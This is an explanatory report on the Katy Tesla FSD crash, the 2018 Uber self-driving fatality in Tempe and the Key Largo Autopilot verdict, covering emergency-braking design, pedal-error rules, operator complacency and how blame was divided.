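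Butler told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". He told paramedics that he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen. Hospital tests showed no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he reported no history of fainting. Investigators found no alcohol or common street drugs in his blood or urine. This evidence makes a medical cause less likely, but normal test results afterwards cannot rule out a brief faint.

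The remaining possibility is pedal misapplication, in which a driver presses the accelerator while meaning to brake. A driver who makes this mistake may press harder as the car speeds up, believing the brakes have failed. That would explain the long press and why the pedal was still down after the crash, but fainting would explain them too. The complaint, however, describes pressure that increased gradually as the car began its turn, which looks less like a sudden attempt to brake.

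### The charge and the lawsuit

Harris County prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, alleging that he caused the death recklessly. The offence carries two to 20 years in prison. In Texas, recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and consciously disregarding it, so Butler's reason for pressing the pedal is central. A driver who believed he was braking, or who was unconscious, was not consciously disregarding a risk at that moment. As of mid-July, Butler had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). He was in jail with bond set at $150,000, and Covering Katy gave 10 August as his next court date.

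Avila's daughter and son-in-law, Jennifer and Justin Barbour, had sued Butler and Tesla within a week of the crash. Justin was in the house and was hurt. They want more than $1 million plus punitive damages, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). Stan compares their argument with the one that led to a $243 million verdict in Florida over the Key Largo crash, which a later section covers.

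The family alleges negligence, defective design and a failure to warn drivers about the system's risks. FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) reports that the family claims in the suit that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or suffered "sudden unintended acceleration".

The evidence published since then supports neither account. FSD had begun to turn left before the end of the street, so its planned route did not lead to the house. The pedal data indicate that a foot was pressing the accelerator. The data show only what the car's electronics registered, so a plaintiff could argue that the electronics were wrong, but investigators found no fault that would support this.

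The family's better argument may be that the car let the driver's pedal override the software, and so accelerated to more than twice the speed limit on a street that was about to end. To win a design-defect claim in Texas, plaintiffs generally have to show that a safer alternative was feasible when the product left the manufacturer. The family would therefore need to describe a car that could have overridden the pedal without creating worse dangers.

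### Teslas and the wrong pedal

Drivers have complained for years that Teslas accelerate by themselves. A petition from December 2019 cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes, and asked NHTSA to investigate 662,000 cars. The agency refused in January 2021, and Insurance Journal (2021) quotes its finding that pedal misapplication had caused the incidents.

Another petitioner blamed an electronic flaw and asked NHTSA to reopen the question. The agency closed that petition on 4 December 2026. It found no evidence linking the proposed flaw to the reported incidents and concluded that driver error was the likely cause. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* puts the number of cars at about 2.2 million.

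In March 2023, Costas Lakafossis, an accident investigator based in Greece, accepted that drivers press the wrong pedal but argued that Tesla's controls make the mistake more likely. When the driver of an electric car lifts off the accelerator, the motor slows the car and recovers energy. This regenerative braking can bring a Tesla almost to a stop without the driver touching the brake. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) reports his claim that driving this way forms a habit that could lead drivers to press the wrong pedal in an emergency.

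NHTSA denied his petition in March 2026. According to Claims Journal (2026), the agency cited the very small number of relevant incidents and data showing that the cars responded as intended. The data do not address his argument, because a car also responds as intended when its driver presses the wrong pedal. The small number of incidents is better evidence, but comparing pedal errors per mile in cars with and without one-pedal driving would test his claim more directly.

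In these decisions, NHTSA looked for defects and found none. It did not address whether a car could prevent some of the harm when a driver presses the wrong pedal.

### Why the accelerator usually outranks the software

In a Level 2 car the human driver is still responsible, so carmakers have an obvious reason to let the driver overrule the software. Pressing the accelerator also lets the driver cancel false braking before the car is hit from behind. The current UN text on AEB accepts flooring the accelerator as an override.

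In FSD, the driver can also press the accelerator to go faster than the software would drive, and FSD stays on and keeps steering. The software may then be planning a path for one speed while the driver imposes another, and a turn that is easy at 15 mph becomes impossible at 50. A driver who only wants to hurry can therefore make the software's next manoeuvre unworkable.

At Katy, there were several signs that pressing the accelerator was a mistake. FSD had planned a left turn, the car was far above the limit on a residential street, and there were only houses beyond the junction. Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, since drivers change their minds about turns and a map may have the wrong speed limit. But together they left no sensible reason to keep accelerating, because even someone fleeing danger would have had to turn at the end of the road.

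A car would have to determine that no path ahead was safe at the speed the pedal press would produce, but not whether its driver was impatient, confused or unconscious. This is difficult early in a press, when there is still clear road and hard acceleration is normal, and becomes easier as the road runs out.

By a rough calculation, full braking could have begun as late as about 1.6 seconds before the crash and still just stopped the car short of the house. This assumes that the car was travelling at 30 mph when the pedal reached the floor, gained speed evenly over the six seconds until it hit the house at 73 mph, and could brake at 8 m/s². It would have covered about 140 metres in those six seconds. If the software had ignored the pedal after one second, the car would have been doing about 37 mph (60 km/h), with more than 120 metres in which to slow down.

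### How pedal-error systems work

Japan asked for UN talks on pedal errors in September 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022). Older drivers were the main concern. In Japan they are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. Drivers over 75 made up 4 per cent of Japan's drivers in 2009 and were projected to exceed 9 per cent by 2025. The number of people aged 65 or over worldwide should double by 2050, so the UN expects more of these crashes elsewhere too.

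Automatic gearboxes add to the problem. British crash data show that seven out of eight pedal misapplications happen in automatics. If automatics and manuals were equally common and covered the same distances, the error would be seven times as frequent in automatics, and the ratio would be higher if automatics were in the minority. A manual gives the driver some protection, because pressing the clutch disconnects the engine from the wheels even if the other foot is on the accelerator by mistake.

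The resulting rule is UN Regulation No. 175, on acceleration control for pedal error. It came into force on 23 June 2025, and United Nations (2024) lists 59 parties. Such regulations set the terms on which countries approve a system and recognise each other's approvals, but do not oblige every country to require the system on new cars. Japan, however, has decided to make pedal-error systems compulsory.

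EVKX's guide *Pedal Misapplication Prevention* describes systems that use ultrasonic sensors, cameras or radar to detect obstacles in the car's intended path. The software combines this information with the car's speed, the selected gear and the position of the pedal. If the driver presses the accelerator at low speed with an obstacle close by, the car may warn the driver, limit its power or brake.

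If a driver floors the accelerator by mistake in a car standing 1.5 metres from a shop window, and the car accelerates at 3 m/s², it reaches the glass in one second at about 11 km/h. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice and brake is too late. Software that cuts the power after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² stops the car within about 22 centimetres.

The international test methods cover similar situations. In one, published by the British standards body BSI, a car accelerates from a standstill towards another car, either forwards or in reverse. A draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adds a pedestrian in front of or behind a car moving at creeping speed. Both methods cover only light vehicles accelerating in a straight line.

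Software can pass these tests without working out what the driver intends. In ordinary driving, however, it is hard to judge whether to intervene, because a driver may have good reasons to press the accelerator near an obstacle, such as climbing a ramp or pulling through a narrow opening. If the software limits the power, the driver can still brake, change gear or steer towards a clear path. Limiting the power also leaves the driver more control than automatic braking does, since the car can continue to creep.

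The rules are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists 2025 proposals to amend the regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* records a May 2026 meeting on a separate global technical regulation. The global regulation could matter to American drivers because the United States takes part in the agreement on global technical regulations but does not apply UN regulations such as No. 175.

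### Would any current system have acted at Katy?

A pedal-error system designed for parking would almost certainly not have prevented the Katy crash. When the pedal reached the floor, the car was already moving and the house was probably more than 100 metres away. By the time the house was close enough for a parking sensor to detect, the car needed about 67 metres to stop.

Conventional AEB offers little more protection. The American and UN rules require it to respond to road users such as vehicles and pedestrians, but Avila was behind a brick wall. Even a system that recognised the house might have treated the floored accelerator as an override.

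In September 2026 Tesla released Automatic Collision Evasion, which can disregard the accelerator at much higher speeds. It switches FSD on during manual driving. According to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026), it can steer, brake or accelerate around an obstacle on a highway when braking alone may not be enough. It works only below 85 mph (137 km/h), on a road that is not slippery, and when it detects no pedestrians or cyclists.

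The feature can also take over from an inattentive driver. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), give the example of someone reaching towards the back seat. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek* reports that this part works between about 36 and 137 km/h, on highways and other roads. Once FSD has taken over, the accelerator has no effect and light braking does not cancel the manoeuvre. The driver has to turn the wheel firmly to regain control.

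| System | When it acts | At Katy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedal-error control | Low speed, obstacle close by | Almost certainly not |
| Conventional AEB | Imminent collision with a road user | Probably not |
| Tesla's evasion of an obstacle ahead | Highways, below 137 km/h | No, because this was a residential street |
| Tesla's takeover from an inattentive driver | About 36 to 137 km/h, on other roads too | Possibly, if the car had detected inattention |

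The last row depends on what happened to Butler. If he had fainted, the car's driver monitoring might have detected it. If he was looking at the road with his foot on the wrong pedal, he might have seemed attentive. It is also unclear whether the feature would have applied, because it is meant for manual driving or an accidental disengagement, and the NTSB described FSD as engaged but overridden.

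### Should software be able to refuse?

The best argument for refusal is that the people at risk may have had no part in the decision. Avila had not bought the car or agreed to supervise its software. A rule that the driver always prevails protects the driver's freedom to act, but she would have suffered the consequences of the driver's error whatever his reason for pressing the pedal.

Some drivers need to accelerate towards an obstacle. A driver trapped on a level crossing may have to break through the barrier to escape a train, and a driver under attack may have to push past a vehicle blocking the road. A system that only measures the distance to the nearest solid object would classify both as mistakes. These cases are rare, but cutting power in one of them could kill the people in the car.

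Misjudged obstacles are likely to be more common. If sensors mistake the top of a car-park ramp for a wall, the driver loses a few seconds, but the same error halfway across a busy junction leaves the car in front of oncoming traffic. A driver who is overtaking may need full power to get back into lane, and the software might withhold it because of the oncoming vehicle. Refusing to accelerate therefore becomes riskier as speed rises, which helps to explain why regulators began with parking.

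Steering adds another danger. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* welcomes collision avoidance but objects to software taking the wheel from someone who has chosen to drive manually. It says FSD has sometimes swerved or braked for no reason, and that Tesla has not explained whether drivers can turn the new feature off. They apparently can do so indirectly, because the feature works only if AEB is enabled and the owner has bought or subscribed to FSD. Teslarati describes an owner who said the feature had "worked flawlessly" near a kerb, but one owner's experience doesn't show how often it intervenes wrongly.

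Deciding who is responsible also becomes harder. Tesla has argued in lawsuits that drivers must supervise its software and remain responsible for the car. MotorBox's *Tesla Automatic Collision Evasion, quando l'auto sterza da sola* (2026) raises a hypothetical case in which the software steers a manually driven car into the next lane, where it hits a motorcycle. That driver never chose to use FSD and may have had no time to supervise it.

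One compromise is to make the driver repeat the command to accelerate, much as AEB systems that disable the accelerator already do. A driver trying to get out of a train's path could do this in about a second, but a driver who has fainted could not, and one who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake will probably keep pressing it.

At Katy the accelerator stayed on the floor for six seconds and was still down after the crash. Software that required a fresh press before accelerating further would have held the speed down whatever the reason for the first press, unless the driver was determined to keep going. The software would still have to detect the end of the road in time, and each mistaken refusal would delay an alert driver by that same second, which matters far more in fast traffic than in a car park.

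## The Uber crash in Tempe: emergency braking left to a human monitor

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if something went wrong.

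The Volvo came with AEB that could detect pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving. Uber's engineers had also limited how hard their software could brake. That left emergency braking largely to Vasquez, who was looking down until about a second before the impact.

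*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, classes the car as Level 3, while the NTSB describes Level 4 as the project's goal. Vasquez had to watch the road throughout, like the driver of a Level 2 car, so neither level describes her job. The system she was monitoring was still in development.

### The last six seconds

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its recorded data and the video of Vasquez give this sequence:

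| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
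| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
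| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez steers | Steers left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The car had slowed slightly by the time of the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The changing classifications did so much harm because the software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal based on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either stationary or travelling along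 the lane next to the car's.

Uber's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Even for pedestrians, it was not programmed to account for the chance that they might cross away from a marked crossing. It could predict this only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed both at marked crossings and elsewhere, because it trained its operators to watch for them. Its test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

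After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the old prediction method was at fault, but weaker evidence of how the new version would handle an unfamiliar situation, since Uber's engineers already knew what had happened in this crash.

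### Why the software did not brake hard

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It held back the braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

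If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision afterwards, the software braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators it added the delay because it worried about false activations. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in experimental software, but it objected to combining the delay with a ban on braking to reduce an impact when the remaining safeguard was one person's attention.

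A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. To stop in that distance, it would have needed to decelerate at 8.4 m/s² from that instant, which is above Uber's limit and just below the 9 m/s² that Tempe police found the car could manage on that road. Brakes take time to build up force, so stopping was no longer realistic.

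If the software had braked immediately within Uber's limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph (49 km/h) instead of 39 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could increase was a large part of the problem, because the car needed more than a second to reach the permitted maximum. Uber later raised that limit fourfold, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph (35 km/h). Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved much less, since the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent.

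Uber also removed these restrictions on emergency braking when it returned to public roads in December 2018, and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so this does not show whether the change would have caused problems at 45 mph.

### The disabled Volvo system

Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons for switching off the factory AEB. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the Volvo's brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands. An earlier explanation, in the NTSB's preliminary report, was that Uber wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

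Both problems were real, but Uber and Volvo solved them within nine months of the crash. Uber changed the frequency of its radars, and the companies agreed when each system should have priority. Uber could presumably have done this work before testing on public roads at 45 mph.

Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Without help from the driver, it avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In the 17 simulations without a collision, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop.

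The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The system was designed to brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, is therefore useful. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

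The Volvo's warning alone could have helped. If a driver had braked fully 1.5 seconds after it, the car would have reached Herzberg at about 20 km/h (12 mph). Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

### What an attentive operator could have done

Investigators found that Vasquez had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the radar first detected her. An attentive driver might still have missed her at that point, because the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road ahead was straight and Herzberg was about 74 metres away.

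The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped the car in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. It seems to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time left before impact. This makes the limit too short, because a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at its original speed. Calculating from the distances gives about 2.6 seconds. A driver who started braking after 1.5 seconds would have stopped more than 20 metres before the point of impact.

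It is harder to establish whether a driver would have noticed her that quickly. It was night, Herzberg wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. In the dashboard video, she appears only about two seconds before the impact. But NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour and found the road considerably brighter than it looks in the video. In a police test four nights after the crash, an officer in the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The test shows that a pedestrian was visible there, but it doesn't establish how soon an ordinary driver would have reacted, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

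After looking up, Vasquez took about one second to steer and about 1.7 seconds to brake. Earlier in the trip, the software had warned her once that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds after the alert. She had less reason to hurry then, with no known danger, but a car travelling at 45 mph covers 60 metres in three seconds. Even an alert at the start of action suppression would have left her little chance of stopping.

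### The job of watching

Uber required its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake while watching both the road and the software. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant taking their eyes off the road. Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile (18 km) loop in autonomous mode 73 times.

On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous lap, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Looking down this much made her likely to miss a hazard eventually.

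Psychologists call this kind of inadequate monitoring automation complacency. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which found it in people monitoring a simulated industrial system, and later research that found it among air traffic controllers. Investigators have also identified it in aircraft crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when the automation rarely fails, because they have less reason to keep checking, so improving the software can make its human monitor less reliable.

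This research helps to explain why Uber's arrangement was risky, but it may not fully explain what Vasquez did. The NTSB calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Video shows her putting a phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so her attention did not simply fade during a dull journey. She may have started bringing a phone because she had become complacent over the 73 earlier loops, or she may have been willing to break the rule from the start. The data do not show which explanation is right.

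Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 other operators who had broken its ban on using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber found them by reviewing video from cameras inside the cars, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Because these checks were rare, they probably missed other violations. Investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed any of Vasquez's video before the crash, and she had received a performance award a few months earlier.

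Until autumn 2017, Uber also had a second employee in the passenger seat, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars with the same staff. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). A second employee might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it much harder for the driver to use a phone unnoticed.

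When testing resumed, Uber brought back the second person and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that, if the driver looked away for several seconds, sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The earlier cameras had also recorded drivers looking away, but nobody watched the footage live.

### What the NTSB concluded

The board found that Vasquez's personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and it named her resulting failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

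The board also counted Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk as a contributing factor. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. Arizona law required her to give way to vehicles, the central reservation had signs against crossing there, and a blood test found a level of methamphetamine that strongly suggested impairment. But the reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Arizona law also required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed.

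The last factor was Arizona's failure to oversee testing. An order that the governor issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing empty cars to declare in writing that the cars met certain conditions, including being able to reach a safe state after a failure. Companies testing with someone in the car had to follow only the ordinary rules of the road. In effect, the state treated the operator as the safeguard but did not ask companies how they would keep operators attentive.

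The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit safety plans that address operator inattention, and that experts review these plans before testing begins. After the crash, Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit scheme that called for a second operator or extra driver training for tests above 25 mph.

In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, suggested that Uber itself had been complacent. He thought the company had dropped the second operator because its tests were going well. Uber said instead that the new tablet had simplified the work and that the change let it run more cars. Either way, the company reduced its safeguards before its software could do without them.

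### Who answered in court

The NTSB does not decide legal liability, and American law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The criminal case went first to prosecutors in Maricopa County, who had worked with Uber and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest.

Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote in a letter of 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She cited a thorough review of the evidence but gave no other explanation. She sent the question of charging Vasquez back to Maricopa County. She also recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the collision video was probably misleading. The NTSB did not adopt its final report, which criticized Uber's management in detail, until November.

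Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019), but no Uber executive or engineer faced a criminal charge over the crash.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The case depended partly on which phone she had been looking at. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip. Police had said the same in 2018, when they called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone, which was on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee.

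It conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB. She said that her personal phone was in her bag, the company phone was on the passenger seat and she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data show that she was not using it. The streaming records cannot prove that she was watching, but the direction of her gaze matches where she had put a phone. If she was reading work messages, Uber's communications would have been part of the distraction, though its policy banned using a phone while driving.

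On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) requires her to compensate victims for their economic losses. The offence is "undesignated", so the court can later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

Vasquez's lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. In fact, her job also involved the tablet Uber had given her, but she was not using it when the car hit Herzberg.

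### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the technology. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly hold someone responsible who had limited control over the system's behavior.

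One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because their instruments led them to think there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core. Newspapers blamed human error, while the poor design of the controls received less attention.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation disengaged, and the pilots had to take control. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, even though lowering it was the correct response.

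Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people assign blame before they know the causes. By contrast, when a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see the fault. Those accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

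The early reaction to the Tempe crash fits this description. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. The NTSB released its preliminary findings about the software two months later. Elish published her article before prosecutors charged Vasquez, who became the only person convicted over the crash. But Elish's argument is about how the public perceives blame, and she offers no theory of criminal law, so the conviction alone cannot prove her right.

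Vasquez also had more control than the people in Elish's other examples. The plant operators and pilots were trying to solve a problem using confusing information. Vasquez could take over instantly by braking or steering, and she only had to look through the windscreen to see that she should. She knew that Uber banned phones, so blaming her for using one does not misattribute responsibility.

The concept does describe how little of the blame reached the people who designed the test. Vasquez had no say in the decisions to disable the Volvo's AEB, restrict braking or remove the second operator. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and so would the Volvo's AEB if Uber had left it on. Neither failure excuses the other, because either safeguard could have worked alone.

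Vasquez's phone use can be both blameworthy and predictable. Uber could not have known that she would be looking at a phone that night, but it had already caught 18 operators using phones and had good reason to expect that someone would do it again. It still ran the cars with one person in each and rarely checked the video.

Elish's idea would fit better if Vasquez had obeyed the phone ban but lost concentration after dozens of uneventful laps. She would then have done nothing deliberately wrong, but the software would still have withheld braking without alerting her.

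## The Tesla crash in Key Largo: how a jury divided the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the dark, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h), left the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

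Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer in this way, while a criminal court, like the one that sentenced the operator in Tempe, decides whether a defendant is guilty.

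### What McGee's foot did

Autopilot on this car combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Together they made a Level 2 system. The car also had forward collision warning and AEB.

Much of what is known about the crash comes from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts both sides agreed on before the trial. McGee was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting, where the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h). He pressed the accelerator to go faster, which suspended the cruise control, including its braking, but Autosteer continued to steer. He never pressed the pedal more than 20 per cent of the way down, and Autopilot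 stays engaged at that level, whereas the driver in the Katy crash pressed it all the way down.

About 66 seconds before the impact, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. According to the order, McGee received no other alerts until Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before the impact. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. If both accounts are right, most of those warnings came more than a minute before the crash, when the car was probably over a kilometre from the junction.

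The car did not record why Autopilot disengaged. When it did, the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, and full braking from that point, at 8 m/s², would still have left it travelling at about 22 km/h (14 mph) on impact. But McGee accepted that an attentive driver could see the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, which at his speed gave him 11 seconds to react.

### Why the car did not brake

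The car detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the end of the drivable surface, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Its collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), but neither activated.

Tesla's explanation is that it designed both systems to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane. The Tahoe was side-on and off the road. Tesla said the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which the software collects data to develop future features but cannot brake or steer. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, gave similar likely reasons, including the Tahoe's angle, the poor light and the car's speed. But he considered the design itself defective because it did not cover such a collision.

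It is less clear whether McGee's pressing the accelerator also disabled the AEB. The two sides disagreed before the trial, and the judge left the question to the jury. Tesla argued that no consumer would expect a car to stop while its driver was telling it to go. But pressing the accelerator lightly to gain some speed is weaker evidence of what a driver wants than flooring it.

Tesla also defended the narrow design as a way to prevent false activation. A car approaching a T-junction has something straight ahead, such as a fence, a house or a parked car, and nearly every driver stops or turns in time. Software that braked hard every time would often do so unnecessarily.

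This argument defends the missing braking better than the missing warning. The plaintiffs said that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away, nearly four seconds before the impact. A driver braking gently from 62 mph, at 3 m/s², needs 128 metres to stop, so attentive drivers would already have been slowing for the junction, and an alarm at that point would have bothered few of them. A driver who reacted to the alarm in 1.5 seconds and then braked fully would have stopped about 17 metres short of the Tahoe, though McGee would first have had to sit up and look.

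No witness identified a 2019 car that would have stopped in these conditions. Tesla tested that year's top-rated models and reported that none could, although the plaintiffs disputed whether its tests were similar enough to the crash. Moore himself never firmly concluded that AEB should have activated.

### The case against Tesla

As well as raising AEB, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road and should have monitored his attention better.

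Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, yet McGee was able to switch Autosteer on there. Tesla could have prevented this by geofencing, which restricts a feature to certain places. The car already used its location and the class of road to impose the 45 mph limit, so it had the information to block Autosteer too.

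Tesla replied that industry guidance left it to the driver of a Level 2 car to decide where to use the system. It said that only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing, and that Cadillac had designed that system for hands-free driving. The judge's order mentions evidence that at least two manufacturers restricted where their systems could be used. By either count, geofencing was unusual at the time but clearly possible.

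The evidence on driver monitoring was more specific to McGee. Autopilot checked his attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. If he ignored several warnings, he received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he would pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and switch Autopilot on again, on average within two and a half minutes. He had already received one strikeout on the journey that ended in the crash, and one more chime would have triggered another.

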